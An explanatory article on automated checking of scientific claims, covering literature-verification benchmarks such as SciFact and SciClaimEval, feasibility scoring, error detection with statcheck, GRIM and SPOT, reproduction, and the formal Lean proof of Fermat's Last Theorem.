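# Automated checking of scientific claims: literature support, feasibility, errors, replication and formal proof

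## What does it mean for a program to check a scientific claim?

Automated checking of scientific claims is the use of computer programs to test statements in science and mathematics. A claim here is a statement specific enough for someone to judge it true or false, or feasible or infeasible. Most of these programs rely on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to answer questions and write prose and code. Others are proof assistants, which check mathematical proofs step by step. Researchers use these programs to answer different questions about a claim, and the same claim can do well on one question and badly on another.

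The most obvious reason to want such checks is the number of papers. arXiv is the largest server for preprints, which are papers posted without waiting for journal review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, counts 9,869 submissions to arXiv in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Its staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. arXiv then limited how often each person may submit, but submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

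Jansen, Hassan and Wang (2025) point out in *MATTER-OF-FACT* that language models can easily generate thousands of hypotheses, but testing each one by experiment would cost far too much. They want a filter that picks out the hypotheses most likely to hold up, so that a fixed budget yields more discoveries. Governments worry instead that a state announcing a new weapon or a working quantum computer may be bluffing. Researchers in *SciFy*, a programme run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, build tools to assess such claims.

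### An alloy and a theorem

Two examples show how the questions differ. *Superconductivity in Cubic A15-type V–Nb–Mo–Ir–Pt High-Entropy Alloys* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes three alloys made by melting together vanadium, niobium, molybdenum, iridium and platinum. It reports that the alloys have the A15 crystal structure, a cubic arrangement of atoms common among older superconductors, and that they superconduct (carry current without resistance). The alloy with the least vanadium superconducts at temperatures up to 5.18 kelvin, about five degrees above absolute zero, and the other two do so up to 4.49 K and 3.61 K.

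The theorem is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, a reviewer found a gap in it, and Wiles published a corrected proof in May 1995. A computer first checked a complete proof in 2026, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes.

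The sentence about the alloy makes three claims: that the five metals form the A15 structure, that the material superconducts, and that it does so up to a particular temperature. In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) ask for claims to be split this way, into statements about one aspect of one thing that a single source can verify. By their rule, "The R₀ of the novel coronavirus is 2.5" is a claim, but a statement about what governments should require of people is an opinion.

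### Six questions for a checker

**Does the literature support it?** Checking a claim against the literature is called claim verification, a task Wadden and colleagues defined precisely. The program receives a claim and a collection of abstracts. It first searches the collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the claim, a step called retrieval. For each abstract it finds, it returns SUPPORTS or REFUTES with the sentences that justify the label, or NOINFO if the abstract does not settle the claim. The correct answer is the one trained human annotators chose for that claim and abstract.

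For the alloy, a search should find the abstract by Liu and colleagues, which states the 5.18 K figure. It might also find *Superconductivity in the A15-type V3(Os1-2xSixGex) medium-entropy alloys* (2026), whose introduction repeats the 2021 findings that the transition temperature falls as vanadium is added and rises with the average number of valence (outer) electrons per atom. Both papers support the claim, but they provide only one set of measurements, since the later paper is citing the earlier one. Wadden and colleagues label pairs of claim and abstract, and they note that a verdict on the claim as a whole would need "a systematic review by a team of experts".

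**Is the paper free of errors?** The program reads a whole manuscript and lists suspected mistakes. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) describes one such program, which looks for technical errors in full-length papers.

Such a checker could find a discrepancy in the alloy paper. The recipe calls for 15 per cent platinum, but the team measured 11.3 per cent in the version that reached 5.18 K. That is a difference of 3.7 percentage points, although they write that the measured compositions agree with the recipe within an error of 2.5. The discrepancy hardly affects the claim that the sample superconducts, but it matters for the finding about valence electrons. Going by the recipe, the three alloys average 6.5, 6.45 and 6.4 valence electrons per atom, and their transition temperatures fall in the same order. The measured compositions give averages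 of 6.36, 6.43 and 6.27, and the trend disappears. It may still be real, because an error of 2.5 points in platinum alone shifts the average by about 0.1, as much as the whole trend spans. Even so, an error check gives a reason to doubt a finding that a literature check would have reported as supported by two papers.

A checker can also wrongly flag a result as a mistake. Liu and colleagues report shielding fractions, a measure of how much of a sample expels a magnetic field, of 101 to 174 per cent. The team explain that the samples' irregular shape distorts these figures and is difficult to correct for, but a program might treat any fraction above 100 per cent as a mistake.

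The right answer is harder to define for errors than for literature support. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) presents SPOT, a set of papers with known errors, each either acknowledged by the paper's authors or supported by a retraction notice. This strict standard leaves out errors that nobody has admitted, as SPOT's creators concede. An error in a paper also doesn't necessarily make its conclusion false. Wiles's 1993 argument for Fermat's Last Theorem had a serious gap that took a year to repair, but the theorem was true.

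**Is it feasible?** A feasibility assessment estimates whether a skilled, well-resourced team could achieve a claimed result with current knowledge and technology. The program receives the claim, often without a supporting paper, and returns a score and an explanation. *SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from −2 (95 per cent confident that the claim is infeasible) to +2 (95 per cent confident that it is feasible).

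One of their examples is the claim that alloys of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum with the A15 structure superconduct at up to 5.18 K. The temperature matches that of the 2021 alloy, which suggests that an expert took the published result and swapped three of the metals, though Costello and colleagues do not name a source. The expert scored the claim −2. Iron, cobalt and nickel are magnetic, and magnetic fluctuations break up the pairs of electrons on which conventional superconductivity depends. A literature checker would probably find no abstract about this alloy and could only return NOINFO, whereas a feasibility checker has to reason its way to an answer.

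The right answer here is an expert's opinion, and Costello and colleagues describe it as one. It can also become outdated, because a new method can make an infeasible claim feasible. For example, before Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, almost all mathematicians thought a proof was out of reach of existing knowledge.

Jansen and colleagues instead get their answers by taking claims from published papers, along with false variants of those claims. They give each claim a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the test forbids evidence. (The same term also describes the date when a model's training data is supposed to end.) The program may search only papers older than the one the claim came from. For the 2021 alloy, a cutoff at the end of 2020 prevents the program from looking up the answer, so it has to work out from older superconductors whether the alloy was likely to superconduct.

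**What would the experiment show?** Some programs predict an experiment's result from its description. For the alloys, a program might receive the three recipes and predict which one superconducts at the highest temperature, or the temperature itself. This requires more than judging feasibility, since a program could be right that some alloy of these metals will superconduct and still be wrong about which recipe does so at the highest temperature. The practical motive, according to *SciPredict* (2026), is to find the most promising experiments before anyone pays to run them.

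The right answer comes from measurement, so experts don't have to agree on it. But it is difficult to keep that answer from the program. The three temperatures were published in 2021, and a recent language model's training data may well include them. The *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a collection of experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, therefore hides the outcomes until the program has committed to a prediction.

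**Can someone else get the same result?** Reproduction means getting the same result from the same data and code, while replication means getting a consistent result from new data. To attempt a reproduction, the program receives the paper with its data and code and returns its own value for each reported number, which should match the paper's. This usually requires an agent, a language model that works in steps with tools such as search, code and a file system.

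Some of the alloy paper is easy to reproduce. Liu and colleagues derive the coherence length ξ, roughly the size of an electron pair, from the magnetic field H that destroys the superconductivity at absolute zero, using ξ = √(Φ₀ / 2πH), where Φ₀ is a constant of nature. A field of 6.4 tesla gives 7.2 nanometres, the figure they print. But an agent would need the raw data to check the 6.4 tesla, and those are available only on request.

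A program cannot replicate a result on its own, because somebody has to melt the metals in an arc furnace under argon, cool them on a chilled copper plate and measure again. A program can estimate beforehand whether a replication would succeed, and the estimate is correct if it matches what happens when a laboratory tries.

**Does the proof hold?** Testing cases cannot prove Fermat's Last Theorem, because infinitely many remain no matter how many a computer tries. The checker is therefore a proof assistant such as Lean. It takes a statement and a proof, both written in its own formal language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Otherwise it returns an error. Nobody needs to label the right answer in advance, because the rules of logic determine it.

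However, they determine it only for the formal statement. If the person who typed in Fermat's theorem had covered only the case n = 4, which Fermat himself could prove, Lean would still accept a correct proof of that much easier statement. Anthropic therefore also used a program to check that the statement its agents had proved was the same as the one in Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean. Anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the whole verification. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a separate project to put the theorem into Lean, compiled the 13 million lines himself.

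### How researchers score a checker

Researchers measure how good a checker is with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with agreed answers and a scoring rule. The agreed answer to an item is its label, such as REFUTES for claim verification or −2 for feasibility.

The share of correct answers is the simplest score, but it is misleading when most items are of one kind. If 95 papers in 100 are sound, a program that approves every paper is right 95 per cent of the time but finds none of the flawed ones. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems, and recall is the share of real problems that the program flags.

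Suppose an editor runs an error checker over 1,000 manuscripts, 50 of which contain a serious mistake. The checker flags 100 manuscripts, including 40 of the faulty 50. Its precision is 40 out of 100, or 40 per cent. Its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. The editor reads 60 sound manuscripts unnecessarily and misses 10 faulty ones.

Both numbers depend on the labels. Suppose a checker pointed out the platinum discrepancy in the alloy paper, but the benchmark listed only errors that authors had acknowledged. This fair observation would count as a false alarm and lower the checker's precision.

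Precision depends as well on the base rate, which is the share of claims that are true, feasible or faulty in the population where someone uses the checker. In the example the base rate of faulty manuscripts is 5 per cent. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the share of sound papers that the checker wrongly flags (here 60 out of 950, or about 6 per cent). Then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

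Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of good and bad items. Jansen and colleagues balanced theirs this way, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The editor's checker would have a precision of about 93 per cent on a test where half the manuscripts are faulty. At a journal where only 1 manuscript in 100 is faulty, the same program would have a precision of about 11 per cent, and the editor would read roughly eight sound papers for every faulty one it flagged.

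## Can a program tell whether the published literature supports a claim?

In 2020, Wadden and colleagues released SciFact, the benchmark that introduced the procedure of retrieving abstracts, selecting the relevant sentences and labelling each abstract. Later work often calls the NOINFO label NOT ENOUGH INFO. Programs soon became much better on SciFact, but they do worse when they must search a large collection or when the evidence is in a table or figure.

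### How SciFact got its claims

A benchmark for this task needs realistic claims and, for each one, the papers that bear on it. Wadden and colleagues got both from citations. A sentence that cites a paper for a finding contains a claim, and the cited paper probably contains the evidence. They collected sentences that cite articles in well-regarded journals such as *Cell*, *Nature* and the *BMJ*. Annotators, most of them life science students, rewrote each sentence as up to three short claims without seeing the cited abstract, so they could not copy its wording. Other annotators then read the abstract, chose a label for each claim and marked the sentences that justified it.

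Researchers rarely cite a paper that contradicts them, so this method produces very few false claims. An expert therefore wrote negated versions of some claims, avoiding words such as "not" that would reveal the label. To see whether other clues remained, the team trained a model to guess the label from the claim alone. It was right 44.5 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 41 per cent a program would score on the same claims by always answering SUPPORTS.

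The finished benchmark has 1,409 claims and 5,183 abstracts. Some of the abstracts are decoys from papers on similar topics, which the citing article mentions in a different paragraph.

### One claim, step by step

One SciFact claim is "Low saturated fat diets have adverse effects on the development of infants." VeriSci, the program that Wadden and colleagues built as a baseline, ranks all the abstracts by the words they share with the claim, giving rare words more weight, and keeps the top three. A small language model then scores each sentence in those abstracts for relevance, and the program keeps the sentences that score high enough. A second model takes the claim and the kept sentences as input and assigns a label.

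The evidence for this claim is a sentence from a trial, which reports that neurological development in the intervention group was "at least as good as the control group". The correct label is REFUTES, because the children on the diet developed no worse than the others. VeriSci found the right abstract but then either missed the sentence or mislabelled it. The sentence is hard to use because it doesn't mention fat. Another part of the abstract explains that the intervention group ate the low-fat diet, but VeriSci's labelling model doesn't receive the rest of the abstract.

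VeriSci also failed on claims that require background knowledge or a step of causal reasoning. Confirming that rapamycin slows ageing in fruit flies, for example, requires knowing that *Drosophila* is a fruit fly. In another case, an abstract reports that removing a protein inhibits tumour growth. This refutes the claim that the protein makes tumours less aggressive, but seeing why requires inferring that the protein promotes their growth.

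To see how the scoring works, suppose a program returns two abstracts for the claim about infants. It labels the trial REFUTES and gives the right sentence, but it also labels an irrelevant nutrition paper SUPPORTS. The trial is the only abstract with evidence, so precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/1. SciFact combines the two into a single number called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67.

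The official score pools the counts over all claims before applying this formula. A program that labelled the trial SUPPORTS would get no credit. One that answered REFUTES but picked the wrong sentence would get credit on the label-only score, but not on a stricter score that also requires the justifying sentences. The stricter score allows at most three sentences per abstract, so a program can't get credit by returning the whole abstract.

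VeriSci scored 46.5 out of 100 on the stricter score. When the team supplied the correct sentences for every relevant abstract VeriSci had found, the score rose to 67.2. When they also supplied the correct abstracts, it rose to 83.3. Finding abstracts, selecting sentences and labelling therefore each accounted for roughly a third of the lost points.

Wadden and colleagues also tried VeriSci on 36 claims about COVID-19 that a medical student had written. The student judged the results plausible for 23 of them. The test was lenient, because a result counted as plausible if at least half of the abstracts returned had reasonable labels and sentences.

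### Reading the whole abstract

The claim about infants suggests an obvious improvement, which is to let the labelling model read the whole abstract. *MULTIVERS* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that reads the claim together with the full abstract, though not the full paper, chooses the label, and then picks out the sentences that justify it. Many language models of the time could take in only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 27 per cent of SciFact's pairs of claim and abstract were longer than that, so the team used a model designed for longer texts. With a standard model in its place, F1 on SciFact fell from 72.5 to 67.6.

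Sentences that make sense only in context are common. The team found them in 46 of the 128 SciFact pairs it examined. MultiVerS scored 14 per cent lower on these pairs than on pairs whose sentences stood alone, and a version that labelled from selected sentences scored 23 per cent lower.

Reading the whole abstract helped only slightly when there was plenty of training data. On SciFact, MultiVerS scored 72.5 and the version that selected sentences first scored 70.9. On two COVID-19 benchmarks, selecting sentences first was marginally better. The gains were large when training data was scarce. With only 45 SciFact claims to learn from, MultiVerS scored 63.3 and the sentence-selecting version scored 53.0. With none, they scored 46.7 and 22.5. A model that labels whole abstracts can learn from papers in which nobody has marked the relevant sentences, such as the many medical papers whose title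 states a finding that the abstract supports.

The COVID-19 benchmarks differ from SciFact in where their claims come from. COVID-Fact collected claims from a Reddit forum and checked them against the scientific papers that users had linked and against documents from a web search. It produced the false versions automatically by replacing important words, so some of the labels are wrong. HealthVer takes its claims from web articles, where false claims occur naturally. MultiVerS scored about 77 on both.

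To compare programs with people, Wadden and colleagues took 151 pairs from SciFact, treated one annotator's labels as correct, and scored a second annotator against them. The second annotator scored 89.1, MultiVerS scored 80.9 when it received the right abstracts, and VerT5erini, a much larger program by another team, scored 81.7. Both programs beat the second annotator at choosing the justifying sentences, but this probably reflects how subjective that choice is. Wadden and colleagues concluded that labelling may be "nearly 'solved'" for short claims, given about 1,000 training examples and an abstract that already contains the evidence. Outside a benchmark, a person or program has to find that abstract first.

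### Half a million abstracts

*SCIFACT-OPEN* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) tested the same kinds of program on a more realistic search. The researchers used 279 SciFact claims and expanded the collection from about 5,000 abstracts to 500,000, without restricting it to prominent journals.

That makes almost 140 million pairs of claim and abstract, too many to label. The team used pooling, a method from research on search engines. Each of four programs contributed the 250 pairs it rated most likely to contain evidence. Experts labelled the 732 pairs that remained after duplicates were removed, and found evidence in 251 of them. The benchmark also keeps the evidence already known from SciFact and treats every unlabelled pair as containing none.

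| Program | SciFact: precision / recall / F1 | SciFact-Open: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| VerT5erini | 64.0 / 73.0 / 68.2 | 25.0 / 67.2 / 36.4 |
| ParagraphJoint | 75.8 / 63.5 / 69.1 | 54.7 / 46.5 / 50.3 |
| MultiVerS | 73.8 / 71.2 / 72.5 | 73.6 / 40.7 / 52.4 |

These programs lost between 19 and 32 points of F1. Much of this loss arises because a collection a hundred times larger contains many more abstracts that resemble the claim without bearing on it. VerT5erini and MultiVerS had performed almost equally well on the small collection. On the larger one, three-quarters of the abstracts that VerT5erini returned as evidence were wrong; its training had included no irrelevant abstracts. MultiVerS, which had trained on 20 irrelevant abstracts for every relevant one, kept its precision but missed 59 per cent of the known evidence.

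The pooling affects the scores. When the team recalculated a program's F1 as if it had not contributed to the pool, the score usually fell by about 15 per cent, because evidence that only this program had found now counted as a mistake. A newer program tested on SciFact-Open would score lower for the same reason if it found evidence that the 2022 programs missed. All of these programs are also older than the general-purpose language models of 2026. Their scores are good evidence that a larger collection makes the task harder, but not of how well a current model would do.

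A single label is not enough for some pairs in the larger collection. In 91 of 206 pairs, the claim and the evidence differed in scope. For example, one claim was that teaching hospitals provide better care than other hospitals, but the abstract reported better survival at teaching centres only for women with gynaecological cancers. The official label for such a pair is SUPPORTS, which overstates the abstract's finding.

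Of the 81 claims with at least two relevant abstracts, 16 had both supporting and refuting abstracts. The original SciFact had no such conflicts. Differences in scope often explained them. For example, most abstracts refute the claim that alcohol reduces the risk of cancer, but one reports a lower risk of thyroid cancer. Wadden and colleagues suggest that programs should also rewrite the claim to fit each abstract. Users would then learn under what conditions the claim holds, which is more useful than a count of papers for and against.

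### Turning a paper into something a program can read

Abstracts leave out most of the evidence in a paper. SciFact's annotators found evidence in only 63 per cent of the abstracts they checked, even though another researcher had cited each paper for the claim. In the other papers, any support has to be in the body, and a program can use the body only after someone has converted it into a suitable format.

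Most papers circulate as PDF files, which mainly record where to print each character. They often don't record which characters belong to the same sentence, column or table cell, so a converter has to work this out from their positions. It can run two columns together, insert a footnote into the middle of a sentence or separate a heading from its numbers. Formulas are especially easy to garble because a symbol's position affects its meaning. If a converter loses a superscript, 10⁻⁸ becomes 10-8. The results table in SciFact-Open prints VerT5erini's recall as 67.2 with the uncertainty, 2.9, as a subscript, which becomes 67.22.9 without the formatting.

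The LaTeX source is a better starting point where it exists. LaTeX, the markup language that most mathematicians and many physicists and computer scientists write their papers in, explicitly marks where each table cell and exponent belongs. In *SciClaimEval*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 180 papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine. They took the text from web versions of the papers and the tables from the LaTeX source, or from the publisher's web pages for medicine, and saved the figures as images.

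Tables still caused trouble. The team wanted them as structured data, with every value attached to its column name. Hand-written rules failed on too many unusual layouts, so the team used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. They checked 100 of the converted tables by hand and found major errors in 19, meaning that the content no longer matched the original. Another 22 had minor errors, such as a missing top row. Images of tables were much more reliable. Of the 100 that the team checked, one was wrong and three had missing or incomplete captions. A stronger model might well make fewer conversion errors, but a program that checks a claim against a wrongly converted table can judge a true claim false even if its reasoning is sound.

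An image of a table preserves the table, but the model has to read the contents from the image. In *Format Matters* (2025), the models tested did better with tables supplied as text than with charts of the same information.

Benchmark builders avoid many of these problems by choosing material that converts well. *SciVer* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) draws on the web versions of computer science papers on arXiv and excludes those with too few tables or charts. *MuSciClaims* (Lal, Kashi and colleagues, 2025) uses only high-resolution figures and excludes any sentence that refers to several figures or to supplementary ones. Ho and colleagues left out appendices. SciVer and SciClaimEval also contain no claims that depend on reading an equation. None of these tests would include a scanned paper from the 1970s or a claim whose evidence is in an appendix. Their scores therefore probably overstate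 how well programs would perform on the literature as a whole.

### Claims about tables and figures

SciTab (2023), an early benchmark of this kind, has 1,224 claims, each to be checked against a single table from a computer science paper. Its successors include MMSci-Eval, which supplies tables as images, and SciAtomicBench, which adds tables from finance and materials science. Others require a program to read figures or to combine several sources.

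The SciVer benchmark has 3,000 claims about 1,113 papers. Computer science researchers wrote claims that nobody could check from the text alone, then made some of them false by introducing factual errors. Random guessing scores 50 per cent. In June 2025 the best of 21 models, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 77.7 per cent, while two experts averaged 93.8 per cent on a sample of 40 claims. o4-mini was right 85.0 per cent of the time when a single piece of information settled the claim, but 67.6 per cent when the claim also required knowledge of the field.

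Wang and colleagues also measured how much a better search would help. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, scored 63.8 per cent when it received all the material for a claim, and 67.0 per cent when it received only the five items that the best search tool picked. With exactly the right evidence, it scored 73.3 per cent. It still got more than a quarter of the claims wrong, so understanding the evidence was a bigger obstacle for this model than finding it.

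MuSciClaims takes its claims from the results sections of papers in *Cell*, *Nature Physics* and the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*. Lal and colleagues wrote a version of each claim that its figure contradicts, for instance by changing "high concentration" to "low concentration". They also paired each original claim with an unrelated figure from the same paper. The best models of June 2025, o3 and o4-mini, reached an F1 of 0.72.

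Models were also much better at recognising supported claims than contradicted ones. When GPT-4o answered without explaining its reasoning, it recognised 93 per cent of the supported claims but only 23 per cent of the contradicted ones. The figures for o4-mini were 84 and 57 per cent. This is a serious weakness in a tool for reviewers, who mainly need to find claims that the evidence doesn't support.

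*ToolSciVer* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports newer scores on both benchmarks, using its own split of the data and only two labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 79.4 per cent of the MuSciClaims items and GPT-5.4 on 75.3 per cent. On SciVer they scored 70.5 and 62.9 per cent, both below o4-mini's score a year earlier. GPT-5.4 seems unlikely to be worse than o4-mini at reading papers. Differences in the choice of claims, the prompt or the amount of reasoning allowed could account for much of the gap.

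Training on the benchmark raised scores substantially. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that anyone can download, scored 74.8 per cent on SciVer before training. After training on other SciVer claims with tools for examining images, it reached 80.0 per cent with Zhou and colleagues' method and 84.4 per cent with an older method. It then outscored GPT-5.4 by more than 17 points. Some of the gain may come from learning how SciVer's writers usually turn a true claim into a false one. But some of the skill seems general, because a smaller Qwen model trained with Zhou and colleagues' method also improved on three unrelated tests of chart reading, from an average of 66.4 to 71.5 per cent.

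Most of these benchmarks cover only a few fields. *M2-Verify* (2026) criticises this narrow coverage and includes medical images, with claims about, for example, where a gastric balloon sits in the body.

### Changing the evidence instead of the claim

SciTab, SciVer and MuSciClaims all include false claims made by editing true ones. Editing can leave traces in the wording, and a model may learn to spot them without looking at the evidence. Ho and colleagues avoided this in SciClaimEval by keeping the published claim and altering the table or figure, for example by changing a number in a cell or swapping two labels in a chart's legend. The same sentence then appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that doesn't, so a model can't tell the two cases apart from the wording alone.

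This design also allows a stricter score, called pair accuracy. A program gets credit for a claim only if it labels both versions of the evidence correctly, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. In Ho and colleagues' first tests, o4-mini had an F1 of 79.1 but a pair accuracy of only 60.6 per cent. It often gave the same answer for both versions.

*Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition on the benchmark among fourteen teams. Two teams reached a pair accuracy of 98.1 per cent. However, the test data contained both versions of each table or figure, and the six highest-ranked teams used this, typically by giving the two versions opposite labels. Deciding which of two versions fits a claim better is much easier than judging a single version, which is all a reviewer has.

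The best team that judged each item separately scored 73.8 per cent. The two winning teams also tested their systems on the development data without comparing items. SciTrue's score fell from 95.7 to 74.4 per cent with Claude Fable 5, and was 70.2 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other winner, Bonn-Juelich Informatics, saw its score fall from 94.3 to 82.7 per cent, though people had reviewed some of the answers in its competition entries.

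The competition didn't settle whether images or structured tables work better. The best team without the comparison scored 71.3 per cent with structured data, slightly worse than with images. Another team, ProvideQ, improved from 71.1 to 82.4 per cent with LaTeX and web versions of the tables. Conversion errors in the structured data may have contributed to this difference, but few teams entered these formats, and those that did had designed their systems mainly for images.

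Ho and colleagues conclude that checking a single claim against its evidence "remains an open problem", but the program from the team that scored 73.8 per cent on pairs scored close to people on individual items. It had an F1 of 86.5, while graduate students and researchers scored 87.9 on tables and 89.6 on figures. The people's scores come from a sample of only 80 items, which is too small to show a reliable difference between them and the program.

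Near-human accuracy may not be enough for routine use. If 5 per cent of the claims in submitted manuscripts don't match their tables, a checker that is right 86.5 per cent of the time on both matched and mismatched claims would give about three false warnings for every correct one. If 20 per cent were mismatched, most of the warnings would be correct. Ho and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how common such mismatches are in real papers.

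## Can a program find the errors in a paper?

Finding the errors in a paper is harder than checking one claim against one table, because the program must search the whole manuscript without being told where to look. Language models have become much better at this since 2025, though they still miss many errors and raise false alarms. A program can find some errors with arithmetic alone.

### Errors that arithmetic can find

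Psychologists usually report statistical tests in a fixed format, such as "t(28) = 2.20, p = .04". The t-value measures how large an effect is compared with the noise in the data, and the 28 reflects the size of the sample. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. The first two numbers determine the third, so the program statcheck can find such strings in a paper, recompute p and compare it with the printed value. In this example p comes out at .036, which rounds to the printed .04. If the paper had printed p = .06, statcheck would flag it as a gross inconsistency, because .036 and .06 fall on different sides of .05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

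Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), in *The Prevalence of Statistical Reporting Errors in Psychology*, ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. Half of the papers with such p-values had at least one that was inconsistent, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. In a later validation study, Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues (2017) found that statcheck flagged 85 to 100 per cent of the inconsistent results and cleared 96 to 100 per cent of the consistent ones, depending on its settings.

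The remaining false alarms tend to involve papers that correct for running many tests. Researchers often raise their p-values to allow for the greater chance of a fluke, and a raised p-value no longer matches its t-value. Schmidt (2016) pointed out in *Sources of False Positives and False Negatives in the STATCHECK Algorithm* that the program therefore tends to flag papers that make this correction, while passing papers that should have made it but didn't.

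Another check, called GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), needs only a mean and a sample size. Suppose 25 people each rate something with a whole number from 1 to 7. Their ratings add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. A mean of 3.48 is possible, because 87/25 = 3.48. A mean of 3.47 is impossible, because the ratings would have to add up to 86.75.

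With 25 people, only a quarter of all two-decimal means are possible, so GRIM would catch about three in four random misprints. With 100 people, every two-decimal mean is possible, so GRIM catches none. It also catches none if 25 people answer four questions each and the paper reports the average of all 100 ratings.

Brown and Heathers (2017) introduced the method in *The GRIM Test*. They looked at 260 psychology papers, could apply the method to 71, and found at least one impossible mean in 36 of those. They asked for the data behind 21 papers and received them for nine, and all nine contained at least one reporting error.

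A failed GRIM test doesn't show which number is wrong. If six of the 25 people skipped the question, a mean of 3.47 is correct (66/19), and the error is in the reported sample size. The test can also give a false alarm if people could answer in half points. Fabricated numbers pass both GRIM and statcheck if they are arithmetically consistent.

Language models can spot bad p-values too, but they may be less reliable at it than a program that recomputes them. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older open models were tested: Pixtral-Large caught about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims and p-value errors, and Qwen2.5-VL caught about a quarter. Neither caught any of the cases in which a paper got the direction of a trend wrong. No formula can catch that kind of error, so a checker has to understand what the paper says.

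### Errors that authors have admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* presents SPOT, a benchmark that tests whether a program can find acknowledged errors in papers. Its creators started with papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv and with comments on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss flaws in published work. About 27,000 of these withdrawals and comments pointed to a specific place in a paper. Filtering for recent papers, and for errors that a reader could detect from the paper alone, left 273. The creators then kept only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, which left 91 errors in 83 papers. Of the errors, 59 led to a published correction and 32 to a retraction. The benchmark contains 37 mistakes in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated or manipulated images, 18 mismatches between numbers in different parts of a paper, and a few errors of other kinds.

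Each model received a paper's full text and images and had to list every error. A listed error counted only if its location and description matched those of a known error. OpenAI's o3 was the best of ten models in spring 2025. It found 21.1 per cent of the known errors (recall), and 6.1 per cent of the errors it listed matched a known one (precision).

The models also rarely found the same errors when they read a paper again. Over eight runs, o3 found on average 18.4 per cent of the errors in a single run and 37.8 per cent in at least one of four runs. Running a model repeatedly therefore catches more errors, but each run also adds false alarms for somebody to check.

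Scores varied greatly by type of error. Over four runs, o3 found 62.6 per cent of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, a model that does not reason at length before it answers, found 44.4 per cent of the duplicated images.

SPOT counts any reported error that isn't on its list as a false alarm, so experts checked the models' reports on two of the papers for real mistakes missing from the list. In one paper, o3 wrongly flagged a conflict between the recommended acid concentration of 0.006 to 0.016 M and the 0.2 M used in every synthesis. The recommended range was for the final mixture, while 0.2 M was the concentration before mixing. Gemini 2.5 Pro found a real unlisted mistake in the same paper, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres. It was the only one the experts found, so most of the other flags on these two papers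 were probably false alarms.

Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, built a larger test from withdrawn arXiv papers alone. Many withdrawal notices say only that a paper contains "some mistakes", so they kept the 1,225 papers whose notice described a specific error that a reader could find in the manuscript, and used 245 of them as a test set. Each model could report up to five problems per paper. It scored a hit if separate runs of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both matched the same reported problem to the notice.

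The best model was again o3, which found the error in 48.2 per cent of papers when given the PDF and 50.6 per cent when given the LaTeX source. Each review with o3 cost about six cents for a PDF and eight cents for LaTeX. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the error in only 11.0 per cent of the PDFs, largely because it reported no problem in 64.9 per cent of them.

The difference from SPOT probably has more to do with the papers than with the models. About half of the test papers were in mathematics and more than a quarter in physics, and o3 was already much better at equations than at images. The scores also vary with the judge. o3 was counted as finding the right error in 80.4 per cent of the PDFs when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, but in only 50.2 per cent when o3 was. Gemini's judgments were too lenient. One of them rated a complaint about an unnumbered equation "extremely likely" to refer to equation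 13. Zhang and Abernethy's estimate of o3's precision, 29.5 per cent, also depends entirely on these two judges.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, published in June 2026, reports the newest SPOT scores. The test used only the 29 equation and proof errors from mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2 per cent) in a single attempt, while the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), using the same model, found 26 (89.7 per cent). PAT divides a paper into sections by theme and uses more computation on the difficult ones. A separate agent reviews each section with access to the whole paper, and another merges the reports and removes duplicates. In one paper, the single attempt treated a false statement about maps between spaces as true, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

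Google's researchers compare these results with SPOT's original best of 21.1 per cent, but that figure covers all types of error, including those in images. They acknowledge that their grader was also more lenient. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found 62.6 per cent of errors over four runs in 2025. The comparison between PAT and a single attempt is much more informative, because both used the same model, papers and grader. However, PAT can search the web, where it might find a retraction notice. Zhang and Abernethy turned off web search for this reason.

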